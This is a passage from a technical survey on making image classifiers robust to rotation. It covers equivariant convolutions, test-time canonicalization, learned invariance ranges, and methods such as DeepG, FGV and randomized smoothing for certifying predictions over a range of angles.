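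The guarantee disappears if we average over only part of the orbit. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) show this in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* for turns of up to 90° either way. Suppose a classifier gives the label 6 a score of 1 if a 6 is tilted by less than 90°, and 0 otherwise. For an upright 6, the average score over these turns is 1. For a 6 lying on its side, the turns take it from upright to upside down, so the average is 0.5.

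No method can make a network exactly invariant to only a limited range of angles for every possible image. If turning any image by 30° never changed the network's output, then six such turns, which make a half turn, couldn't change it either. A digit reader can be stable only near the orientations in which digits normally appear, which is enough for its task. Benton and colleagues report that training usually makes networks nearly invariant over the intended range, even though averaging alone doesn't guarantee it.

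If the output should rotate with the picture, the program can turn each output back before averaging. For example, to mark which pixels belong to an object, the program runs a segmentation network on the picture in all four quarter-turn orientations, rotates the four masks back to match the original, and averages them. The averaged mask is exactly equivariant to quarter turns.

### Rotating the filters

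A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map. Shifting the image shifts the feature map, but rotating the image doesn't normally rotate the feature map. Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant convolution solves this for quarter turns by applying every filter in all four orientations.

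Take a filter ψ that gives high values where the left side is brighter than the right, an image x with two bright pixels, and the same image x′ after a counterclockwise quarter turn:

$$\psi=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter fits into the image at four positions, so each feature map has two rows of two values. At the top left of x, the sum is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. The table gives all the results, with a slash between the rows of each map.

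| Filter turned by | Feature map of x | Feature map of x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 0 / 1, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 1 |
| 90° | 0, 0 / −1, 0 | 0, 0 / 2, 1 |
| 180° | −2, 0 / −1, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, −1 |
| 270° | 0, 0 / 1, 0 | 0, 0 / −2, −1 |
| Largest of the four at each position | 2, 0 / 1, 0 | 0, 0 / 2, 1 |

An ordinary layer would produce only the 0° maps, and those of x and x′ aren't rotated copies of each other. With all four filters, every map of x reappears among the maps of x′, turned by 90° and moved to the next filter orientation. For instance, the 0° map moves to 90°, and the 270° map moves to 0°.

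If we take the largest of the four values at each position, a step called pooling, we get one map that still turns with the image. The largest value in that map is invariant, and here it is 2 for both images.

A filter in the next layer needs four grids of weights, one for each orientation of the filter before it. To rotate such a filter, the program turns each grid and also moves it to the next orientation. Cohen and Welling write the operation as

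$$[f\star\psi](g)=\sum_{h}\sum_k f_k(h)\,\psi_k(g^{-1}h),$$

where f is now the output of the previous layer, k numbers its sets of feature maps, and g and h range over all combinations of a shift and a quarter turn. Deep layers can therefore still use the orientations of features, which improved accuracy in practice. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. Pooling over the four orientations after every layer reduced this to 3.21%, and pooling only at the end reduced it to 2.28%.

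Each filter now produces four feature maps, or eight if the network also handles flips. To keep the total number of weights about the same, Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters for quarter turns and divided it by about three when they added flips. Running a layer takes about as much computation as running an ordinary layer that stores all the rotated filters separately.

The method can help even if the data don't have the full symmetry. CIFAR-10 objects usually appear upright, but building in quarter turns and flips lowered the error rate of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) couldn't reproduce these error rates and reports a larger improvement, from 13.10% to 8.06%. Neither test used augmentation. With random flips and small shifts in training, the improvement was smaller in both papers.

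With pooling at the end, the network is invariant to quarter turns before training begins. The label must therefore be the same for all four orientations, and developers can't allow quarter turns but exclude half turns.

### Why other angles are not exact

The proof that the feature maps rotate with the image requires the rotation to map the pixel grid exactly onto itself. A 45° rotation does not, so the program has to interpolate both the pixels and the filter weights. We could add filters rotated by 45°, but they would approximate the original filter, and the feature maps would match only approximately.

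This helps explain the equivariant network's poor results in Yang and colleagues' test. Its guarantee covers quarter turns, but the test used angles of up to 30°. With standard training, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.9%, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary network. The equivariant network needed training on rotated copies to do well.

A network designed to ignore orientation may not do so exactly, even for quarter turns, if a layer keeps only every second value. From a row of four values, such a layer keeps the first and third. After a half turn, those positions hold the original fourth and second values, so the layer keeps different values. From a row of five, it keeps the first, third and fifth, which are the same three values before and after a half turn.

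### Keeping the orientation when a task needs it

An equivariant network can also produce an output that depends on orientation. In the example above, if we take the largest value in each feature map but don't pool over the four filter orientations, we get (2, 0, 0, 1) for x and (1, 2, 0, 0) for x′. The quarter turn shifts the numbers by one place, with the last moving to the front. A final layer that gives each place its own weight can use such shifts to tell a 6 from a 9.

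*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses the same layers for two kinds of task. When the task is to classify a tissue image, the network's final layer discards position and orientation. When the task is to mark regions, the network pools over the filter orientations but keeps the positions, so the marked regions rotate with the tissue.

The wrong final layer can make a task impossible. Benton and colleagues trained an equivariant network with an invariant output to predict how far a photograph of a face had been rotated. It failed because its output had to be the same at every angle.

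### Turning the picture to a standard orientation

The fifth method leaves the classifier as it is and changes the picture. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, developed a program called FoCal for large pretrained models. For rotations, it makes eight versions of the picture, 45° apart, and gives each one a number called its energy, which should be low for typical-looking pictures. The classifier then receives the version with the lowest energy:

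$$t^*=\arg\min_{t}\,E\big(t(x)\big),\qquad \text{output}=f\big(t^*(x)\big)$$

If the same photograph is turned upside down, the program makes the same eight versions and chooses the same one, so the output doesn't change. This assumes there is no tie and ignores interpolation error. If the photograph is tilted by an extra 20°, the eight versions are different and the output could change.

This guarantee holds even if the energy function is a poor one. A program that always chose the upside-down version of a photograph would be just as stable, but the classifier would probably make many mistakes. Singhal and colleagues point out that for accuracy, at least one version must resemble the pictures the classifier handles well, and the energy function must score that version better than unusual ones.

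FoCal combines two energy functions. The first uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and is low when one class name fits the picture much better than the average class name does. The second uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The generator predicts noise more accurately for typical pictures, so FoCal adds noise to each version of the picture and measures how accurate the prediction is.

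FoCal needs no extra training. On rotated ImageNet photographs, it beat PRLC, an earlier method that trains a separate network to choose the orientation, by up to 11%. In a small comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy on rotated images was 72.0% with augmentation, 72.1% with FoCal and 73.2% with both. FoCal's main drawback is the extra computation each time it is used, because two large models must score every version of an image before the classifier can start. Singhal and colleagues suggest first checking whether the image needs turning. In a preliminary test, comparing an image's energy with those of its two sideways versions identified upright images with 95% accuracy.

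Spatial transformer networks, an older design, have a component that predicts a transformation and applies it before classification. This component is not guaranteed to bring two rotated copies of an image to the same orientation. In Yang and colleagues' SVHN test, a spatial transformer network trained on random copies had a worst-case accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 84.9% for the equivariant network. The missing corners of rotated images can also mislead a component that learns to standardise orientation. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) therefore blacks out everything outside a central disc.

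Standardising the orientation doesn't help to distinguish a 6 from a 9, because the program turns both to the same standard image. If the orientation matters, the program has to store the angle it applied, so that it can pass the angle to a later step or turn a segmentation mask back to match the original picture.

Cameras often tag photographs with their orientation, so there is no need to guess it if the tag is correct. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested models that estimate camera positions from a set of photographs. A few rotated photographs lowered every model's accuracy. The paper recommends using the tag when there is one, and otherwise a program that estimates the direction of gravity. That program misses most upside-down photographs, so they need a separate check. None of the fixes solved the whole problem. The experiments used sets of 12 photographs, mostly with artificial rotations.

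### Learning the range of angles

Developers may not know how much rotation a task allows. Benton and colleagues' method, Augerino, learns the range during training. It rotates each image by random angles between −θ and θ, averages the predictions, and adjusts θ along with the network's weights.

The training loss alone gives no reason to increase θ, because a network that recognises 6s only when they are nearly upright may fit the training data as well as one that tolerates more tilt. Augerino therefore subtracts λθ² from the loss to reward a wider range of rotations. While the labels stay correct, the training loss hardly changes, so the λθ² term increases θ. Once the rotations turn some images into examples of another class, the training loss rises sharply and θ stops growing.

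Benton and colleagues tested Augerino on pictures of two video-game characters. The pictures were tilted by up to 45° from either upright or upside down, and the label gave both the character and which way up it was. Turning any of these pictures by up to another 45° can't take it past the halfway point between upright and upside down, and Augerino learned a range of about 45° either way. For the face photographs, where the task was to name the angle, the range shrank to 0.003 radians, or about 0.2°. On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy when it averaged four copies of each image in training and 92.2% with only one copy, compared with 92.6% for a standard fixed augmentation.

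Learning the range can fail for several reasons.

- **The reward has the wrong strength.** Benton and colleagues found that λ hardly mattered in their tests. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, disagree, and report that Augerino may need separate validation data to choose λ. The result also depends on how the program expresses the range. For example, measuring θ in degrees instead of radians makes θ² about 3,300 times larger. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) describes a similar method, AugNet, which found the right angle for the video-game characters with its own reward but missed it with Augerino's.
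- **The classes need different ranges.** Augerino uses one range for every image, as *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out. A 0 can tolerate a half turn but a 6 can't, so the 6 restricts the range for both. The paper proposes learning a separate range for each class.
- **The training data lack the conflicting class.** If a collection contains 6s but no 9s, an upside-down 6 doesn't conflict with any label, so nothing stops the range from growing to 180°. The network will then be wrong if someone uses it on 9s.
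- **The allowed angles are not one continuous range.** A task may allow half turns of an 8 but not quarter turns, and a range centred on 0° can't include 180° and leave out 90°.

Immer and colleagues avoid the reward by using the marginal likelihood. This measures how well a model explains the training data on average over all the weights it might have, instead of only for the best ones:

$$p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w,\theta)\,p(w)\,dw$$

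Here w stands for the weights and 𝒟 for the training data. A model with the right invariance tends to score higher because it can fit the data with a less precise choice of weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it. The method raised test accuracy by up to 8 to 10 percentage points on standard image collections.

Another option is to let a built-in symmetry hold only approximately. In the filter example, we could multiply each of the four rotated filters by its own adjustable number. The layer is exactly equivariant when all four numbers are equal, but training can make them unequal if upright features matter more. Perin and Deny list several methods for relaxing equivariance. These methods give up the exact guarantee so that the network can use orientation where it helps.

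### Why networks break symmetries in their data

Networks sometimes give different answers for rotated inputs even when the training data are perfectly symmetrical. The usual explanations are that the network can't represent the symmetrical solution or that training stopped too early. Chlon and Chlon describe another cause: a small model may do better if it breaks the symmetry.

They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare two items. A head describes each item by k numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. Suppose it has to judge how closely two directions in space agree, using the sum

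$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3.$$

The sum x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ doesn't change if both directions rotate together, but it needs three products. A head with k = 2 can use only two of them. If it uses x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, for example, it leaves out the third axis, so its answer can change when the directions rotate. The only rotation-invariant head with k = 2 gives the same answer for every pair, which is worse than leaving out one axis.

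More complicated comparisons need further blocks of 5, 7 and more products, and a symmetrical head has to use all of each block or none of it. In one example with k = 6, the best head captures a signal of 3.64 by using the blocks of 1 and 3 products and part of the block of 5, while the best symmetrical head captures 2.92. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, symmetry increases the expected log loss by (3.64 − 2.92)/(2σ²), or 0.36/σ².

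Chlon and Chlon trained heads with k numbers, for each k from 1 to 20. As the theory predicts, only those with 1, 4, 9 and 16 numbers were symmetrical, the sizes at which complete blocks fit exactly. The prediction was less reliable for heads trained more realistically, with attention concentrated on a few items. In that test, heads that broke the symmetry outperformed the best symmetrical head at 16 of the 20 sizes.

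These were small experiments on artificial directions in space, and the theory doesn't cover rotations in the image plane without flips. Heads in large models often have 64 or 128 numbers, which is enough for many complete blocks of this kind. So it's unclear how much this effect contributes to the errors of image classifiers. Where it occurs, averaging over the orbit restores the symmetry without increasing the loss, but training a smaller model to imitate the average can break the symmetry again.

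## Proving that a prediction holds over a range of angles

A certificate is a proof, exact or at a stated level of confidence, that a classifier's prediction for a particular image stays the same under every transformation in a given range, such as all rotations between −10° and 10°. Neither the training methods described so far nor a grid search can guarantee this.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a program finds a certificate. The definition requires a correct label because a prediction can stay the same over the whole range of angles and still be wrong.

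Certified accuracy is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper limit. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 test images correctly. An attack finds a harmful angle for 15 of these, and a program certifies 60 others. The worst-case accuracy is then between 60% and 75%. For each of the remaining 15 correctly labeled images, either the attack missed a harmful angle or the method of proof was too weak.

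### When a program can check every version

Some transformations produce so few versions of an image that a program can check them all, with no special proof method. A square image has at most eight versions under quarter turns and flips, so the program can run the network on each one and compare the answers. If all the answers match, the prediction is proved to hold for that image under those changes. The same check works for shifts by whole pixels. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 versions, including the original.

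Rotating an image over a range of angles produces a finite number of different images if the software gives each new pixel the value of the nearest old one, because a pixel's value can change only when a different old pixel becomes the nearest. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) mentions an earlier method that used this to check rotations one by one. The method becomes infeasible with bilinear interpolation, because pixel values then change continuously with the angle and a range of 1° contains infinitely many different images.

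### Enclosing all the rotated images

One way to check infinitely many rotated images is to enclose them in a larger set that is simpler to describe. If the network labels everything in the larger set correctly, it also labels every rotated image correctly.

As an image turns from 0° to 1°, each pixel's value follows a curve. The simplest way to bound these values is to use the lowest and highest value on each pixel's curve, but this ignores how pixels change together. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 while its neighbour darkens at the same rate from 0.6 to 0.2. Their sum is 0.8 at every angle, but the separate ranges allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.2. A proof based on these ranges would therefore require the network to give the right answer for many images that no rotation produces.

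DeepG, a program from 2019, uses limits that depend on the angle. For each pixel it finds two straight lines, one below the curve and one above it:

$$\underline{A}\,\theta+\underline{B}\ \le\ g(\theta)\ \le\ \overline{A}\,\theta+\overline{B}$$

Here g(θ) is the pixel's value at angle θ. In the example the two curves are straight lines, so the limits match them exactly, and adding the limits gives 0.8 again.

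Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG, a faster version of DeepG. Both programs first rotate the image by sampled angles. Suppose a pixel's value is 0.2 at 0°, 0.5 at 0.5° and 0.4 at 1°. The lower line should be as close as possible to these values on average without passing above any of them. The best line rises from 0.2 at 0° to 0.4 at 1°, so at 0.5° it is 0.2 below the pixel's value.

DeepG finds such lines with a general-purpose optimisation program, which must solve a separate problem for each pixel. Super-DeepG relies on the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise raising it would reduce the gaps. It takes each sampled value in turn, calculates the best slope for a line through it, and keeps the best of these lines. The result is the same, but a graphics processor can do the calculation for all pixels at once. In a test with handwritten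 digits, using more than ten sampled angles brought no significant improvement.

### Allowing for the angles in between

A line that lies below three sampled values may still be above the curve elsewhere. If the pixel darkens briefly at 0.1°, none of the three samples will show it. The program therefore needs a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. It can calculate this limit from the rotation formula and the original pixel values.

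Suppose the gap changes by at most L = 0.5 per degree. Super-DeepG cuts the range of 1° into N equal parts, say 10, and calculates the gap at the middle of each part. No angle is more than 0.05° from the nearest midpoint, so between midpoints the gap can shrink by at most

$$\frac{L\,(\overline{\theta}-\underline{\theta})}{2N}=\frac{0.5\times 1}{2\times 10}=0.025.$$

If the smallest gap at any midpoint is 0.01, the smallest gap anywhere is at least 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015, so the curve could dip up to 0.015 below the line. The program lowers the whole line by 0.015, after which it holds at every angle in the range. It raises the upper line in the same way. With 250 parts instead of 10, the margin subtracted from the smallest gap would be 0.001 instead of 0.025.

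DeepG applies the same rule step by step. It finds the part where the guaranteed gap is lowest, cuts that part in half, and repeats this until the margin is small enough. This focuses the computation on the parts that need it, but each step has to wait for the previous one. Super-DeepG cuts the whole range into equal parts at the start, so it can process them all together.

### From pixel values to a prediction

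A verifier, a program for proving properties of networks, then carries the limits through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron calculates 2a − b, where a is between 0.2 and 0.4 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. When the limits are lines instead of fixed numbers, the verifier does the same kind of arithmetic on expressions that contain θ, so it keeps some information about which values rise and fall together.

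At the end, the verifier has a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. The prediction holds throughout the range if the lowest score of the true class c is higher than the highest score of every other class i:

$$\min_{i\neq c}\big(\underline{f_c}-\overline{f_i}\big)>0$$

If the digit 6 always scores at least 2.1 and no other digit can score more than 1.8, the program certifies the image. If those bounds are 1.9 and 2.0 instead, the result is inconclusive. The 6 may still win at every angle, because its lowest score and another digit's highest score might belong to different angles, or to pictures in the enclosure that no rotation produces.

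Enclosures fit more closely over short ranges, so these programs divide a long range into intervals and prove that the prediction holds over each one. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the images with intervals of 6° and 98% with intervals of 1°. The 1° intervals require 60 proofs per digit, all of which must succeed.

### How much the exact methods can prove

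The table compares the two programs on the same networks with intervals of 1°. The times are in seconds per image.

| Images and range | Correct when unaltered | Certified | DeepG time | Super-DeepG time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |

On MNIST, every digit the network classified correctly also received a certificate, so no method could have done better with this network. On CIFAR-10, DeepG took 40 minutes for one small photograph. DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, which explains part of the difference in speed. Each percentage is based on only 100 test images.

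Cohen and colleagues also tested Super-DeepG on a Tiny ImageNet network that had no special training for rotations. Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 photographs for rotations of up to 5° either way, taking 3.73 seconds per image. It divided the range into intervals 0.02° wide, so each certificate combined 500 proofs. DeepG is too slow to be practical for networks and images of this size.

Another way to improve on DeepG is to make the limits themselves more flexible. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines for each limit:

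$$\max_{j}\big(\underline{w}_j\theta+\underline{b}_j\big)\ \le\ g(\theta)\ \le\ \min_{j}\big(\overline{w}_j\theta+\overline{b}_j\big)$$

At each angle, the lower limit is the highest of the lower lines and the upper limit is the lowest of the upper lines. In the earlier example, the pixel's value rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.4. An upper limit made of two lines can also rise and then fall, but a single line can't. The method, called PWL, settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

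With intervals of 6°, the more precise PWL certified 91 out of 100 digits at 28.3 seconds each, while Super-DeepG certified 86 at 1.14 seconds each. When Cohen and colleagues shortened the intervals to 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98 and took less than half a second per digit. In this comparison, using shorter intervals worked better than describing each interval more precisely. However, the researchers could not run PWL, so they took its figures from its published results.

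### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, used the simple enclosure, which has only a lowest and a highest value for each pixel, and made it extremely fast. Their program, FGV, first calculates which original pixels can contribute to each new pixel and how much. This calculation depends on the angle and the image's size but not on its content, so FGV does it once and reuses the result for any number of images. Typically more than 99% of the contributions are zero, and FGV stores only the rest.

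This made certification fast enough to use during training. For each training image x with label y, the program picks a random angle θ and minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(x_\theta),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(x_{\theta\pm\nu}),y\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss ℓ on the image rotated by θ. The second covers all angles within ν of θ. In this term, f̂ is the worst set of scores that the limits allow, with the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest for every other class. The weight κ balances the two terms. Training therefore rewards both correct answers and narrow limits on the network's scores.

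| Images and range | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | 32.2% | 17.4% |

FGV was fast enough to certify full test sets of 10,000 images, taking an average of 0.00045 seconds per digit. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training and data augmentation was 71.2% accurate on unaltered images, and DeepG certified 65% of 100 images. FGV also certified 65% of the same 100 images, so the new training method raised accuracy on unaltered images by about nine percentage points without reducing the share certified.

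FGV works much less well on networks without this training. For one CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV certified only 23% of the images over ±10°, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG. With intervals ten times shorter, FGV took ten times as long and certified no more images. Training for certification is therefore a good option for a new network, but developers who can't retrain an existing network need the closer limits of a method like Super-DeepG.

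### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

The exact results above are all for small images. Limits tend to become looser with every layer, which makes proofs difficult for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's final answers.

The program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent label. Together, the network and this voting procedure form a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The most frequent label has a probability of at least p_A, and no other label has a probability above p_B. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image closer to the original than

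$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

To find the distance between two images, we square the differences between their pixel values, add the squares and take the square root. A random number from the standard normal distribution is below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius R is (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64.

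The guarantee works because adding noise to either of two similar images can produce almost the same pictures, only with somewhat different probabilities. In the example, changing the image by a distance d can't lower the leading label's probability below Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). This bound is Φ(0), or 50%, at d = 0.64, so the label still has a majority at any shorter distance.

A distance of 0.64 is small. It allows one pixel to change by 0.64, or 100 pixels to change by 0.064 each. A rotation of several degrees usually changes an image by much more, so pixel noise alone can't certify a useful range of angles from a single starting image.

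### Why two rotations do not equal one

An alternative is to vote over randomly rotated copies instead of noisy ones. Fischer and colleagues prove that this works for any transformation whose steps add up exactly, so that turning by 10° and then by 5° is the same as turning by 15°. The formula for the radius is the same, but gives a result in degrees. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 30° and the probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction would hold for any rotation of up to about 38°.

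Digital rotations don't add up exactly. Li and colleagues give the example of rotating an image by 15° twice, which produces a slightly different picture from rotating it by 30° once. Each rotation blends neighbouring pixel values, so the second rotation blends values that the first has already blended.

Suppose someone rotates an image by 15° before giving it to the classifier, and the classifier then happens to rotate it by another 15°. The network receives a picture that software has interpolated twice. If the classifier had instead rotated the original by 30°, the network would have received a picture interpolated only once. The proof assumes that these two pictures are identical, but they aren't, and the network could label them differently.

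Voting over rotated copies can be a good defence even without a proof. Fischer and colleagues tested ordinary networks on the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30° either way. Voting over 1,000 random rotations raised accuracy from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet.

To get a proof as well, they combined random rotations with pixel noise. The program finds a limit E on how far the twice-rotated picture can be from the once-rotated one. Voting over pixel noise then keeps the network's answer the same under any change up to E. Interpolating twice instead of once therefore doesn't change the answer, and the proof for random rotations holds.

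On a simplified version of ImageNet with ten classes, 50% of the images received a certificate for rotations of up to 30°. On the full ImageNet, 6% did with the same settings, and estimating E separately for each image raised this share to as much as 16%. For both collections, a proper limit on E would have taken too much computation, so the researchers estimated it from randomly chosen angles. These certificates therefore cover only attackers who choose angles at random, not those who search for the worst one.

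### Safe distances around sampled angles

Li and colleagues found a way to certify ImageNet photographs against any choice of angle. Their method, TSS, needs only pixel noise, but it uses many starting images instead of one:

- The program rotates the original by N evenly spaced angles.
- For each rotated image, it estimates the probabilities of the labels from noisy copies and calculates the radius R within which the label is safe.
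- It calculates an upper limit M on the distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest of the N sampled ones.

If all N images get the correct label and M is smaller than the smallest R, every rotated image is within a safe distance of a sampled one. With the earlier radius of 0.64, an M of 0.5 would give a certificate. If M were 0.7, the program would have to use more angles or stop without a certificate.

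To find M, the program divides the space between each pair of neighbouring angles into finer steps. It measures the distances at these steps and adds a margin for the angles in between, again using a limit on how fast they can change. If L is that limit for the squared distance, and the program uses n finer angles in each space, the margin for a range from a to b is

$$\frac{L\,(b-a)}{(N-1)(n-1)}.$$

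For the finer steps, the program only has to rotate the image, which takes much less computation than running the network on thousands of noisy copies. In one CIFAR-10 setting, N was 556 and n was 200, so the program checked about 110,000 angles but needed noisy copies for only 556 of them.

With up to 10,000 copies per angle, certifying one photograph could still take more than five million runs of the network. The program avoids most of these runs by moving to the next angle as soon as R is clearly larger than M, and by stopping work on an image at the first angle that fails. Certification took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 but between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

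The table shows the percentage of 500 test images for each task. The attacks tried to find harmful angles within the same range.

| Images and range | Certified | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |

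On MNIST, the smoothed classifier's true worst-case accuracy is between 97.4% and 98.2%, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong. That range is 0.8 percentage points wide, compared with more than seven on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the ordinary network did about as well as the smoothed classifier under attack, and slightly better when the attacker chose angles at random (40.0% against 37.8%). It was also much more accurate on unaltered photographs (74.4% against 46.2%). The smoothed classifier therefore gives up 28 percentage points of ordinary accuracy for a guarantee, without any measurable gain against these attacks. But a stronger attack might lower the ordinary network's score, and that network has no certificates to show how far the score could fall.

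Li and colleagues think that rotation alone is too weak an attack to show the difference between the ordinary network and the smoothed classifier on ImageNet. When the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 20%, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 21.2%, while the smoothed classifier's was 36.8%. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy against the combined attack was 26.8%.

More noise makes R larger for the same probabilities, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was 55.6% accurate on unaltered photographs, but only 9.8% had certificates. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 46.2% and the share with certificates rose to 30.4%. At 1.0, both fell, to 32.2% and 20.0%.

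### How the two guarantees differ

A certificate from DeepG, Super-DeepG, PWL or FGV is exact, meaning that no angle in the range can change the prediction if the program's reasoning is correct. Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, because the program estimates the label probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. Li and colleagues allowed an error probability of 0.1% per certificate, so up to ten in every 10,000 certificates could be false on average. Yang, Laurel and colleagues argue that such a risk may be unacceptable in uses such as driving.

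The two kinds of certificate also apply to different classifiers: an exact certificate covers the network itself, while a smoothing certificate covers the vote. The network needs only one run to classify an image, but the vote can need up to 10,000. Switching from the certified vote to the plain network to save time loses the guarantee.

When the program has the original image, as it does during a test, most methods of both kinds can prove that all of its rotated versions will get the same label. In use, the program may receive an image that someone has already rotated, without the original. Fischer and colleagues point out that rotating this image back doesn't restore the original, because of interpolation. So a certificate for further rotations of the received image doesn't prove that the original would have had the same label. Small changes to pixel values don't cause this problem, because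 if the received image is within a distance of 0.5 of the original, the original is also within 0.5 of the received image.

For this reason, certified accuracy on a test set usually estimates the share of similar images that are safe, but doesn't prove anything about the next image that arrives. Fischer and colleagues describe a stronger method, which works out every original that could have produced the received image. In their example, an image has been rotated by between 23° and 26°, and the program calculates that a certain pixel of the original had a value between 0.73 and 1. With such limits for every pixel, it can calculate how large the interpolation error could have been.

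That method takes a lot of computing time because the program must repeat the calculation for each new image. A faster version uses an error limit that holds for at least 99% of images like those in the training data. The researchers tested this version on 100 handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, the classifier gave the correct label and certified that the unseen original would have received the same label.

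### Camera movement, runways and steering

Rotating a picture in its plane corresponds to a camera rolling to one side. Cameras on cars and aircraft also turn left and right, tilt up and down, and move. These changes of pose are easier to handle for a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway, because every view from the front shows the same surface, and a formula called a homography converts one view into another.

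Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the PWL method to such views. Suppose a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a movement known as yaw. If f is the focal length in pixels and x_c is the horizontal centre of the picture, a pixel at horizontal position u in the new picture takes its value from this position in the old one:

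$$u_0=x_c+f\cdot\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi}$$

With a focal length of 500 pixels and a turn of 5°, the pixel at the centre takes its value from the point 44 pixels to its right. A pixel 200 pixels to the right of the centre takes its value from 53 pixels to its right, and one 200 pixels to the left of the centre takes its value from 49 pixels to its right. The picture therefore stretches unevenly as it moves, which no combination of rotating and shifting in the image plane can reproduce.

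The proof has to exclude cases where the formula's denominator reaches zero, because the position then becomes infinite and there is no limit on how fast the pixel's value can change. In the example, this happens for the pixel on the right only after a turn of about 68°, when it would show something at a right angle to the camera's original direction.

If the camera only turns in place, the formula is valid for any scene. If it also changes position, the surface must be flat and nothing may block the view of it. Durand and colleagues report limits up to 7% tighter and calculations up to 89% faster than with the earlier PWL program. They found systematic weaknesses to changes of view in networks from a standard verification benchmark, and practical weaknesses to camera movement in a network that judges whether a runway is visible.

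Finding a runway's position is harder to certify than judging whether it is visible, because the correct bounding box moves with the camera. Super-DeepG so far covers only classification, and Cohen and colleagues name object detection as their next step.

Exact methods can already certify a network whose output is a number. Yang, Laurel and colleagues trained networks to choose a steering angle from a photograph of the road, then calculated limits on the steering angle when the photograph was rotated by up to 2° either way.

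| Training | Average error, unaltered photographs | Average certified error | Average width of the certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotations of up to 2° | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| The same, with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Training for certification | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

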